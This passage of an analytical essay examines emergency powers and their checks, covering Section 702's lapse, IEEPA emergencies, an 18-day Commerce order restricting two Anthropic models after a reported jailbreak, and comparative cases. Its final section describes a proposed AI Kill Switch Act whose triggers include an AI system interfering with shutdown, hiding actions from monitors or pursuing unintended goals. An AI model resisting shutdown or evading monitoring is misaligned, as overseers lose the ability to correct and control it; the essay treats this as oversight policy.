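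Unlike the AUMF, Section 702 had a sunset clause. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, each time without a general warrant rule. In the spring of 2026 Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who worked on mortgage policy, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and Democratic support for renewal collapsed (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). On 11 June the House failed to pass a short extension before leaving for a recess (Roll Call, 2026, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*). Members of both parties had opposed the attempts to extend it. The law expired the next day, although by the government's count it supplied information for over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

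So far the lapse has not stopped the surveillance. The FISA court approved another year of it in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) says that orders already in force continue until they expire, which Sledge says will be on 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The long transition has also removed the pressure on legislators to decide, and a month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found them in no hurry.

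By 20 November 2026 Congress had still not renewed the law. Some supporters wanted to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before a new Congress, with Democratic majorities, took over in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) names Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, as one of them. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to act before January and predicted that a renewal in early 2027 would produce "a very different 702".

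The executive might also try to act without Congress. Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen in the Senate urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Bush had authorised surveillance without Congress in October 2001, but he had done so in secret.

### Two readings of the same events

In *Power and Constraint* (2012), Goldsmith draws a fairly hopeful conclusion from the years after 2001, arguing that the presidency was watched more closely than in any earlier war. The Supreme Court took cases it would once have refused. Military lawyers reviewed targets and detentions, the CIA's own inspector general investigated its interrogations, reporters published secrets, and civil liberties groups sued for documents. Their combined pressure changed most of the disputed policies by the end of Bush's term. Goldsmith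 thinks this also explains why Barack Obama, who had campaigned against those policies, kept so many of them. By then, courts and Congress had trimmed them and given them a legal basis, which left the presidency with narrower but more secure powers.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think law had little effect on these events. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they extend their argument that courts are slow and ill-informed to legislatures, and conclude that Madison's system has broken down. Congress passes broad statutes, and judges rule late and mostly uphold what the executive has done. Presidents are still constrained by their need for votes, public approval and the cooperation of people who doubt their motives. A president who wants to be believed may therefore accept limits voluntarily, for example by appointing members of the other party or publishing his reasons. On their account,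 Obama kept Bush's policies because he faced the same threats and voters.

Both accounts can explain Obama's conduct, so it doesn't show which is right. Deciding between them requires cases in which law and public opinion conflicted, or in which the public knew nothing.

The events of March 2004 are hard to square with Posner and Vermeule's view that politics constrains presidents more than law does. The public could not object to a secret programme, and Bush gave up part of it because a handful of his own lawyers thought it illegal. Posner and Vermeule could answer that he feared the scandal of mass resignations in an election year, and he probably did. But the resignations would have been a scandal because the lawyers thought the programme illegal, so the political damage would have come from a legal judgment. Richard Pildes made a similar objection to the book as a whole in a 2012 review,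 arguing that presidents lose support when people believe they are breaking the law. *Boumediene* is even harder for Posner and Vermeule to explain, because foreign terrorist suspects had no votes and very little sympathy, and Congress had recently passed a statute against them.

Delay and secrecy are problems for Goldsmith's account. The interrogations and wiretaps went on for years even though inspectors, lawyers and a few members of Congress knew about them. Goldsmith was also one of the lawyers his account credits. A year after his book came out, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency had been collecting the records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The FISA court had secretly approved this since 2006, under one of the two Patriot Act sections that Congress had not made permanent, and the intelligence committees knew and let it continue.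 Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015, after two years of public anger, roughly as Posner and Vermeule would expect. An appeals court had ruled a month earlier that the statute did not allow it.

A president can also remove some of the officials who monitor the executive branch. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general at once. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. In September 2025 his administration began killing suspected drug smugglers at sea. An article in Just Security describes these strikes as the culmination of 25 years of executive branch legal reasoning that was often secret and unreviewable. Goldsmith had described a system that developed under presidents who tolerated it, however reluctantly.

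The different fates of the AUMF and Section 702 are also a problem for the view that politics alone restrains emergency powers. Both had critics in both parties in 2026. Party politics explains why Section 702 lacked the votes for renewal that June, and a different choice of intelligence chief might have saved it. But opponents of the AUMF need a majority to repeal it, and very likely two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto, whereas opponents of Section 702 only had to prevent a majority for renewal. That difference exists because Congress wrote an expiry date into Section 702 in 2008.

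## How long do emergency powers last, and do they damage democracies?

American national emergencies also expire unless renewed. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the limit at one year. Only Congress can renew Section 702, but the president can renew an emergency himself by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and sending it to Congress within the 90 days before the anniversary. This breaks Rossiter's rule that the people who hold emergency power should not decide when it ends.

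### The statutes of 1976 and 1977

Congress wrote the act after its committees found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than forty years. As Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) explain in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, presidents had relied on a 1917 law against trading with wartime enemies. Congress extended that law to peacetime in the 1930s, and later presidents used it to freeze foreign assets, restrict exports and put a tariff on all imports.

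The 1976 act sets the procedure for declaring, renewing and ending an emergency. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 grants the emergency power presidents use most. To use it, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then freeze foreigners' property and ban transactions with them, though the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the act does not let him impose tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service, no agency has to investigate the threat or make findings first.

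In return, Congress kept the power to end any emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and doesn't go to the president.

Congress lost the power to end a national emergency by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto, because of an immigration case. An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the United States after his student visa expired, but the House of Representatives overruled the judge by a resolution of its own. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held by seven to two that Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. The same reasoning ruled out concurrent resolutions, so in 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

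Because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 146 of the 435 representatives, or 34 of the 100 senators, if every member votes. Riegelhaupt reports in *Manufactured Emergencies* that in 2019 the House voted by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41 to end President Trump's border wall emergency. Those votes would have been enough under the original act, but they were too few to override his veto.

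*Chadha* only partly explains why Congress so rarely ends emergencies. Congress first used the act's fast procedure for ending an emergency with the 2019 resolution, and until 2023 it had never tried to end one that invoked IEEPA. Because it hardly ever votes on emergencies, Congress is deferring to the president, whatever majority it would need to end one. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

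### Counts and renewals

By January 2024, presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA, and 39 were still in force. An update of the same report, coordinated by Casey, puts the figures at 77 declared and 46 in force as of 1 September 2025. In those twenty months, presidents declared eight new emergencies and only one ended.

Casey and colleagues found that emergencies invoking IEEPA often last nearly a decade. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) also covers emergencies outside IEEPA. Presidents declared the first 33 emergencies on its list between November 1979 and 14 September 2001, and nine of them were still in force in June 2026. Presidents revoked nearly all the others, and Congress ended none.

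The oldest US national emergency still in effect concerns Iran. Jimmy Carter declared it on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981. On 5 November 2025 Trump renewed the emergency for another year because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and the two countries were still carrying out the agreements of January 1981, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2025). The United States has had a separate emergency over Iran since 1995. When Trump (2026) renewed that one in March 2026, he explained that it was distinct from the one about the hostages.

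The emergency declared over the hostage crisis has become the legal basis for a long-term policy. It no longer fits the ordinary meaning of the word, because nothing about the crisis still calls for an immediate response. The government sometimes loses track of its emergencies. The Brennan Center found no sign that anyone had ended or renewed a third emergency concerning Iran, declared in April 1980. It also says that the 1995 emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because it was renewed late.

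### Why temporary powers stay

An emergency ends if the president does nothing, but a short notice each year renews it. Ending one can release frozen property and lift bans on trade, and the president must defend those results. A president who let the Iranian emergency lapse would seem to be making a concession to Iran, even if his only reason was that he thought the crisis of 1979 was over. Officials prepare the renewal notice every year, and some experts regard the process as a formality.

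Other institutions also come to depend on the power. Congress has repeatedly directed presidents to impose sanctions under IEEPA, so some of its policies now rely on emergencies that it could in theory end. A Treasury office administers the sanctions, and banks employ people to comply with them. If the emergencies ended, much of this work would need another legal basis or would have to stop.

Some scholars see little wrong with this. Casey and colleagues report the view that IEEPA lets presidents quickly carry out what Congress wants, and sanctions on foreign governments often have wide support. But Congress can't easily show that its support has ended. It can pass an ordinary law or let a subject drop, but neither will stop a president from continuing to renew an emergency.

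### Export controls, 1983–2018

The United States has controlled exports of sensitive goods and technology since the 1940s. From 1979 the controls rested on the Export Administration Act, which Congress several times failed to renew before it expired. Each time, the president kept the regulations in force by declaring an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), citing the possible effects of a lapse in the controls as the foreign threat.

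| Emergency declared | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|
| October 1983 | December 1983 | 2 months |
| March 1984 | July 1985 | 15 months |
| September 1990 | September 1993 | 3 years |
| June 1994 (declared again that August) | April 2001 | 6 years 9 months |
| August 2001 | Still in force in June 2026 | Nearly 25 years |

Based on the dates in the Brennan Center's list, one of these emergencies was in force for about 28 of the 35 years between October 1983 and August 2018. Congress had included a sunset clause so that it would have to reconsider the controls, but the clause lost its effect once presidents could replace the statute with an emergency declaration, because the controls then continued even if Congress failed to act.

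In August 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which has no expiry date and gave export controls a proper statutory basis, as Rossiter would have wanted. But the emergency declared in 2001 continued, partly because Congress had kept a few sections of the old act, on missiles and chemical and biological weapons, and told the president to enforce them through IEEPA. Trump renewed the emergency in August 2025.

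The export controls began as ordinary law, so this isn't simply a case of an emergency power becoming permanent. The emergencies kept the controls in force through long periods when Congress had not agreed on a replacement, and by 2018 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and its licensing system depended on those emergencies. The bureau has since asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million (S&P Global, 2026).

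### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable was for general use and had safeguards against misuse, including hacking. Mythos lacked some of these safeguards and went to a limited group of users.

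Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and that it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

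The government declared no emergency for this purpose and did not invoke IEEPA. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

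Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and an existing emergency over communications technology, but only as alternatives the government might have tried. It argues that they would have been an even weaker basis than the one the government used.

Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence would use or obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (iTnews), which drew on a copy of the letter. He gave no supporting facts. Two days later, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with weaknesses in Fable, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The immediate cause seems to have been a report that researchers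 had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other companies' models could also find, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, later told Congress that the government had evaluated the risks itself.

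The legal case for the order was doubtful. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign national. Mayer Brown also notes that the bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export. A bill to let the bureau regulate remote access was still before Congress.

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June, letting approved partners use Mythos, and withdrew it on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement and set no criteria for doing so. The law firm is not neutral, since it represented a customer that sued over the order, but it quotes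 the letter directly on this point.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether his department had followed the consultation process in the 2018 act (the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). At a hearing in July, Kessler said that other departments had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one. Members of both parties criticised the bureau for acting through private letters or for making too few general rules.

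No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers, but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The fastest major ruling after September 2001 took more than a year and a half, so an 18-day restriction normally ends before courts can review it. Courts have yet to settle whether using a model remotely counts as an export, and the government can rely on its own interpretation next time.

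The order was far shorter than almost any declared emergency, which counts in the government's favour. But it also escaped the weak checks that come with a declaration, because the department did not have to publish the order, renew it every year or face a vote on ending it. It may also have changed behaviour after it ended. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow a voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release. The government completed the rules for that process in August. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that they were still unpublished in mid-October. By then the advocacy group Protect Democracy had gone to court to obtain them (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

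### Emergency rules in other countries

About 90% of countries have emergency provisions in their constitutions. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, and at least 125 did so during the Covid-19 pandemic. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) compares 351 past and present constitutions on 31 features. It scores how much extra power each one gives the government and statistically groups similar constitutions into six types.

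Some of the trends they found would probably have pleased Rossiter. In 1979, just under 19% of constitutions limited an emergency to a set period and let the legislature decide on any extension. By 2017, about 36% did. The share that forbid dissolving the legislature during an emergency, a ban that would have mattered in Germany in 1930, rose from about 4% to 15%. Other trends favour the executive. Between 1950 and 2017, the share of emergency constitutions that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59% to 81%, and the list of permitted reasons grew longer. Austria is the only country to have abolished its emergency provisions without later bringing them back.

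These figures describe what constitutions permit and leave out statutes and decrees, including IEEPA, one of the most heavily used emergency laws in the world.

### Do emergencies cause democratic decline?

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if the usual risk in a given year were 4%, it would rise to 7%, and most democracies would still not decline. The estimate depends on the method. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same number of countries and the same years but put the increase at 59%.

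A difference of this size could appear even if emergencies did no harm. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries have leaders who want to weaken the checks on them, and that democracy declines in 30% of those countries and 10% of the other 80, whether or not the leader declares an emergency. If 10 leaders in each group declare one, democracy declines in 20% of the countries with emergencies and 12.5% of those without.

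| | Led by someone hostile to checks | Other | Declines | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency declared | 10 | 10 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 20% |
| No emergency | 10 | 70 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 12.5% |

In this invented example, democratic decline is 60% more likely under an emergency, although emergencies caused none of it. A war or an economic collapse could produce a similar correlation by leading to both an emergency declaration and decline. Researchers can adjust for the severity of a crisis and how democratic a country was beforehand, but they can't observe a leader's intentions.

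The title of Lührmann and Rooney's 2019 paper compares an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a serious illness and also make it worse. That year they applied their findings to the border wall emergency in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, warning that it had put the United States "into the bad company of eroding democracies". The comparison with eroding democracies is loose, because the country had already been under at least one declared emergency for almost forty years, and most of those emergencies only imposed sanctions on foreigners. The wall emergency was different because the president used it to get money that Congress had refused him. He said when he announced it, "I didn't need to do this." This suggests that the danger comes more from the leader's aims than from the declaration itself.

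The pandemic offers a partial test, because so many governments declared emergencies for the same reason, whatever their leaders' intentions. *Pandemic Backsliding*, a spring 2020 forecast by V-Dem, a Swedish institute that measures democracy, put 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline. If declaring an emergency were enough to damage democracy, the risk should have been similar in every country that declared one, but V-Dem evidently expected it to vary. Its leading example was Hungary, where Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had been weakening the courts and the independent press since 2010, and where parliament let him rule by decree with no end date on 30 March 2020. Breaches of democratic standards were not associated with lower reported Covid-19 mortality, which makes it harder to justify them as necessary to save lives, although governments that commit such breaches may also under-report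 deaths.

If hostile leaders account for the whole correlation, stricter emergency laws would achieve little, because such leaders would find other means. The Israel Democracy Institute studied five stable democracies that later declined, and found that their governments used formal emergency powers, other powers that worked similarly, and emergency rhetoric. Because the study included only countries that declined, it can't show how often such methods fail or do no lasting harm. It does suggest that counting declared emergencies misses relevant uses of other powers and rhetoric.

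Emergency powers can still let a leader hostile to democracy do what he otherwise could not. Hitler already wanted a dictatorship in February 1933, but the decree after the Reichstag fire cleared the way for the Enabling Act. Emergencies are therefore probably both a symptom of democratic decline and, in some cases, a cause of it, though the available data don't show in what proportion. A time limit that only the legislature can extend is an obvious safeguard, and nearly two-thirds of constitutions still lacked one in 2017. Such a limit would not have restrained Orbán in 2020, because his party held two-thirds of the seats.

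## When do rival branches resist, and which rules help them?

Unlike Orbán's parliament, those with the power to check a leader in the following four cases used it when the leader said the country faced an emergency.

### Four checks that held

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared a strike would cut off the supply of weapons, so on 8 April he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents this power and decided against it. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next day and offered to accept its decision, but Congress neither approved nor stopped it.

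The steel companies resisted instead, and their lawyers went to a judge within hours. On 29 April District Judge David Pine ruled against the government, whose lawyer had told him that the constitution limited the powers of Congress and the courts but not those of the executive. The Supreme Court took the case without waiting for the appeals court. On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, it ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had acted without authority, and he returned the mills. The companies were defending their property and profits, but the justices had no such stake. Roosevelt or Truman had appointed all nine, so party loyalty should have favored the government, yet two of Truman's four appointees voted against him.

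The British case began with the London bombings of 7 July 2005, which killed 52 people. Tony Blair's government wanted to hold terrorist suspects for up to ninety days before charging them, and Blair refused every offer of compromise. On 9 November, the House of Commons rejected the plan by 322 votes to 291. As Vermeule recounts, 49 Labour members voted against their own prime minister, who had not lost a Commons vote in eight years in office. The rebels and the opposition parties objected on grounds of civil liberty, though the opposition also had a political interest in defeating Blair. The rebels then proposed a limit of 28 days, which passed. Polls suggested that most voters supported ninety days, so the rebels were not simply following public opinion.

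South Korea's National Assembly acted much faster. President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose opponents controlled the Assembly, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. He accused them of paralysing the government and spoke of "anti-state forces". The constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members demands it. The main events, in approximate local times, were:

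- 22:27: Yoon declares martial law on live television.
- 23:00: A military decree bans all political activity, including the Assembly's. Police block the gates, and members start to climb the fences.
- 23:50: Special forces begin to land by helicopter in the grounds.
- 00:35: Soldiers break windows and enter the main building, where staff have barricaded doors with furniture.
- 00:48: The speaker opens the session.
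- 01:01: All 190 members present vote to end martial law.
- 04:27: Yoon announces that he will comply, and the cabinet ends martial law minutes later.

The vote came about two and a half hours after the declaration. The members were defending their institution and quite possibly their own freedom, and no other case in this history comes closer to the motive Madison described. Thousands of people who had gathered outside helped them, some by lifting members over the fences, and many soldiers were slow to use force.

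Cabinet deliberation, which the constitution requires before martial law begins, failed as a check on Yoon. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that Yoon called in 11 cabinet members shortly before his broadcast, and that several of them testified that he had simply informed them of his decision. He called nine others too late or not at all. Ministers are poorly placed to stop a president because they owe him their jobs.

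The fourth case is the Supreme Court's ruling on President Trump's tariffs. On 1 February 2025, Trump declared the first of the emergencies he used to justify the tariffs, relying on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Small importers and a dozen states sued that April. On 20 February 2026 the Court held by six to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them. Trump had appointed two of the six justices in the majority. By then, more than a year after the first declaration, the government had collected well over $100 billion from the tariffs. On the day of the ruling, Trump announced a new global tariff under a trade law that limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

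### Three explanations

These cases are all successes, so the features they share may also be common among failures. The table compares them with three cases in which a check failed.

| Case | Was the emergency doubtful? | Did people from the leader's side break ranks? | Could a simple majority of legislators act at once? | Did the check hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mills, 1952 | Partly | Yes, justices from his party's presidents | No | Yes, in 55 days |
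| Ninety-day detention, 2005 | No | Yes, 49 members | Yes | Yes, before the power began |
| Martial law, 2024 | Yes | Yes, 18 members | Yes | Yes, in hours |
| Tariffs, 2025–2026 | Yes | Yes, two of his appointees | No | Yes, in about a year |
| German budget decree, 1930 | Yes | No | Yes, but the president could dissolve parliament | No |
| Exclusion of Japanese Americans, 1942 | Not to most people then | Yes, two Roosevelt appointees dissented | No | No |
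| Border wall, 2019 | Yes | Yes, 25 members of Congress | No, because of the veto | No |

A doubtful emergency makes resistance easier, since people who see no danger have little to fear from delay. Yoon's was the most doubtful. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court sentenced him to 23 years in prison over drone flights into North Korea. According to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026), the flights were meant to provoke the North to create a pretext for martial law. Justice Robert Jackson warned of something like this in the steel case when he wrote that the framers probably suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". Doubt was not enough to end the border wall emergency, even though Trump himself said he didn't need to declare it. In Britain, resistance did not depend on doubting the emergency, because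 everyone agreed that the threat was real and disagreed about whether the police needed ninety days to deal with it.

People from the leader's own side broke ranks in all four successful cases, but their votes were not always needed. South Korea's opposition supplied 172 of the 190 votes against martial law, and only 151 were required. The other 18 came from Yoon's party, whose votes became necessary later. Impeaching him required 200 votes, and the opposition had 192 seats. A first attempt on 7 December failed because nearly all of his party stayed away. A week later, 204 members voted to impeach him, including at least twelve from his own party.

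Vermeule suggests that such rebels may find it easier to resist than the earlier model of blame implies. After another attack, a president or prime minister would take most of the blame for having too little power, while each legislator would take only a small share. Individual members can therefore refuse quietly and leave the risk to everyone else. This may help explain why 49 Labour members voted against ninety-day detention when most voters wanted it. It doesn't explain why almost nobody in Congress voted against the authorization of force in September 2001, when the blame would have been spread just as thinly.

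The border wall emergency gives the best evidence about voting rules, because we can compare how the same votes would count under different rules. Thirteen Republicans in the House and twelve in the Senate joined the Democrats in voting to end the emergency. Under the South Korean rule, which allows no veto, it would have ended that day, but Trump's veto kept it going.

A legislature that can vote quickly by simple majority still needs protection from the executive. The Reichstag could do this in 1930, but Hindenburg responded to its vote by dissolving it. A South Korean president cannot dissolve the National Assembly, so Yoon could stop the vote only by force. If the soldiers had reached the chamber half an hour earlier, the simple-majority rule might not have helped.

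The two American rulings don't fit any of this very well, because courts are slow and don't need a majority of legislators. In both cases, the president had no clear authority from Congress. This fits the conjecture of Epstein and colleagues about war cases, although the tariffs were not a war measure. The challengers in both cases were also businesses with money at stake, and they sued at once. Fred Korematsu and Robert Liversidge, by contrast, were individuals whom the government had described as a danger to the country, and legislators had authorised the measures used against them in broad terms.

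Popularity may matter too. Truman's approval rating was about 30% in the spring of 1952 and Yoon's was about 20% in late November 2024, compared with 86% for George W. Bush a week after the September 11 attacks. There are too few cases to separate the effect of a doubtful emergency from that of an unpopular leader, especially as voters are less likely to believe a leader they dislike. The comparison still suggests that doubt and division motivate people to resist, and that the voting rule determines whether enough of them can do so in time.

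### Who declares the emergency?

Rossiter wanted someone other than the holder of emergency power to decide when it begins. Germany's present constitution applies this idea to military attacks. Parliament declares a "state of defence" by a two-thirds majority, with the consent of the chamber that represents the states. If parliament cannot meet in time, a joint committee of 48 members from both chambers decides. If the committee cannot act either and an armed attack is under way, the declaration counts as already made.

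German lawmakers wrote these rules with Article 48 in mind. *Securing Democracy?* (Khakee 2009) compares 28 European countries and finds that those with recent experience of authoritarian rule or of misused emergency powers, such as Germany, Greece, Portugal and Spain, often have detailed rules of this kind. Others leave emergencies to ordinary law or to an unwritten doctrine of necessity. Human rights treaties do little to narrow these differences, because they list rights that governments may never suspend, including the right to life and freedom from torture, but do not specify how the branches should divide power in an emergency.

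The rule fails if the separate body is separate in name only, as Yoon's cabinet was, or if the same disciplined party controls both that body and the executive. It also fails if frightened legislators approve whatever the executive proposes. The executive can avoid the rule by not declaring an emergency, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it restricted two of Anthropic's models by letter under ordinary export law. A rule about declarations therefore works only if the executive cannot use the same powers without declaring an emergency.

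### Expiry dates and rising majorities

A sunset clause requires those who want to keep a power to win a vote to renew it. This worked in Britain with the 28-day limit on detention without charge, which the 2006 act required Parliament to renew every year. In January 2011 a new government let it expire, returning the limit to fourteen days without having to persuade anyone to repeal a terrorism law.

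Legislators can sometimes get a sunset clause because the executive is in a hurry. In Vermeule's account, when the administration objected to the Patriot Act's sunset clause, Tom Daschle asked the White House negotiator whether the president would veto the bill over it, and the negotiator had to say no. Vermeule concludes that urgency weakens whichever side is more impatient for a deal, and in 2001 that was the president. But the gain was modest, because Congress later made most of the expiring sections permanent. Sunset clauses also fail when the executive can renew the power alone, as with American national emergencies, or can use another power in place of the expired law, as presidents did with export controls.

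Bruce Ackerman designed a stricter version in *The Emergency Constitution*. The executive could act alone only until the legislature could meet, perhaps for a week. A simple majority could then authorise emergency powers for two months. Extending them for another two months would require 60% of the votes, the next extension 70%, and every later one 80%. He also wanted the opposition to hold a majority on the committees overseeing the emergency, so that the government could not hide its actions from the legislators whose votes it would soon need.

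Take a chamber of 100 in which everyone votes and the government's party has 55 seats.

| Period | Votes needed | Votes that can end the emergency | Opposition votes the government needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–2 | 51 | 50 | 0 |
| Months 3–4 | 60 | 41 | 5 |
| Months 5–6 | 70 | 31 | 15 |
| Each two months after that | 80 | 21 | 25 |

Under Ackerman's rule, the government can start an emergency alone, but by the seventh month it needs the votes of 25 of the 45 opposition members, and it must win them again every two months. The American system is nearly the reverse, since 34 senators can keep an emergency going, whereas 21 members could end one under Ackerman's rule.

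A party with 67 of 100 seats, roughly Orbán's share, could win the first two votes alone. It would need three opposition votes to continue past the fourth month, so in principle the rule would have stopped Orbán where an ordinary time limit would not. But two-thirds of the Hungarian parliament can also amend the constitution, so a rule requiring rising majorities protects only against governments with too few seats to abolish it.

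The rule also gives a minority great power. If a real threat lasts more than six months, 21 members can end the emergency even if the other 79 think it should continue, or they can demand an unrelated favour in exchange for their votes. Ackerman accepts this risk because he worries more about emergencies that become normal. A government that still needed a particular power could ask for it through an ordinary statute, and legislators would then at least have to debate it as a lasting change.

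In 2004, the civil liberties lawyer David Cole objected to Ackerman's proposal to let the government detain people for weeks without the evidence that the law normally requires, and then compensate the innocent. Cole considered this wrong however soon the emergency ended. The voting rule limits how long the government can treat people this way but does nothing for those detained in the first two months.

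Mark Tushnet, an American constitutional scholar, doubts that any such rule can control emergency power. By Khakee's summary, he thinks democratic institutions cannot control it and only citizens who mobilise to defend democracy can. The crowd outside the National Assembly in Seoul is partial evidence for his view, since fewer members might have reached the chamber without it. But the crowd could not end martial law by itself, and what it did was help 190 members hold a vote that the constitution had made binding.

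Another weakness of Ackerman's rule is that Congress would probably have met all its thresholds in the six months after the September 2001 attacks, including the first vote that required 80%. The Senate passed the Patriot Act almost unanimously, and about 80% of Americans still approved of President Bush in March 2002. The rule is better suited to ending an emergency after public unity has faded than to restraining the government before then.

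### Review afterwards

Courts, inquiries and voters can also judge emergency measures once the facts are clearer. South Korea has taken this further than most democracies. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for offences that included violating his cabinet's right to deliberate and using his security forces to resist arrest. He also received a life sentence for insurrection in February 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). He has appealed, and prosecutors want the death penalty. The appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

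These sentences may deter a future president, but only one who expects to fail. If Yoon's troops had stopped the Assembly from voting, he would probably have controlled the prosecutors who later charged him. So later review depends on a faster check working first.

Review also comes too late to repair some harms. The steel companies got their mills back within two months, but a court can't give people back the years they spent in a camp. A tariff refund paid to an importer does not reach the customers who paid higher prices. A late ruling does not always change the policy either, because a president who loses under one statute may be able to use another. Review works best when a court can suspend the measure while it considers the case, as Judge Pine tried to do before a higher court put his order on hold.

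### Two proposals for dangerous AI systems

Two American proposals from 2026 apply these designs to AI. One lets an official act first and a court review the decision later, while the other requires the government to go to court before it acts.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require companies with very costly and profitable AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to restrict a system or switch it off after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Covered incidents include an AI system that interferes with a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from a monitor or pursues a goal that its developer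 and operator did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary who issued the order to reconsider it, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill gives Congress no vote on the orders and sets no end date for them.

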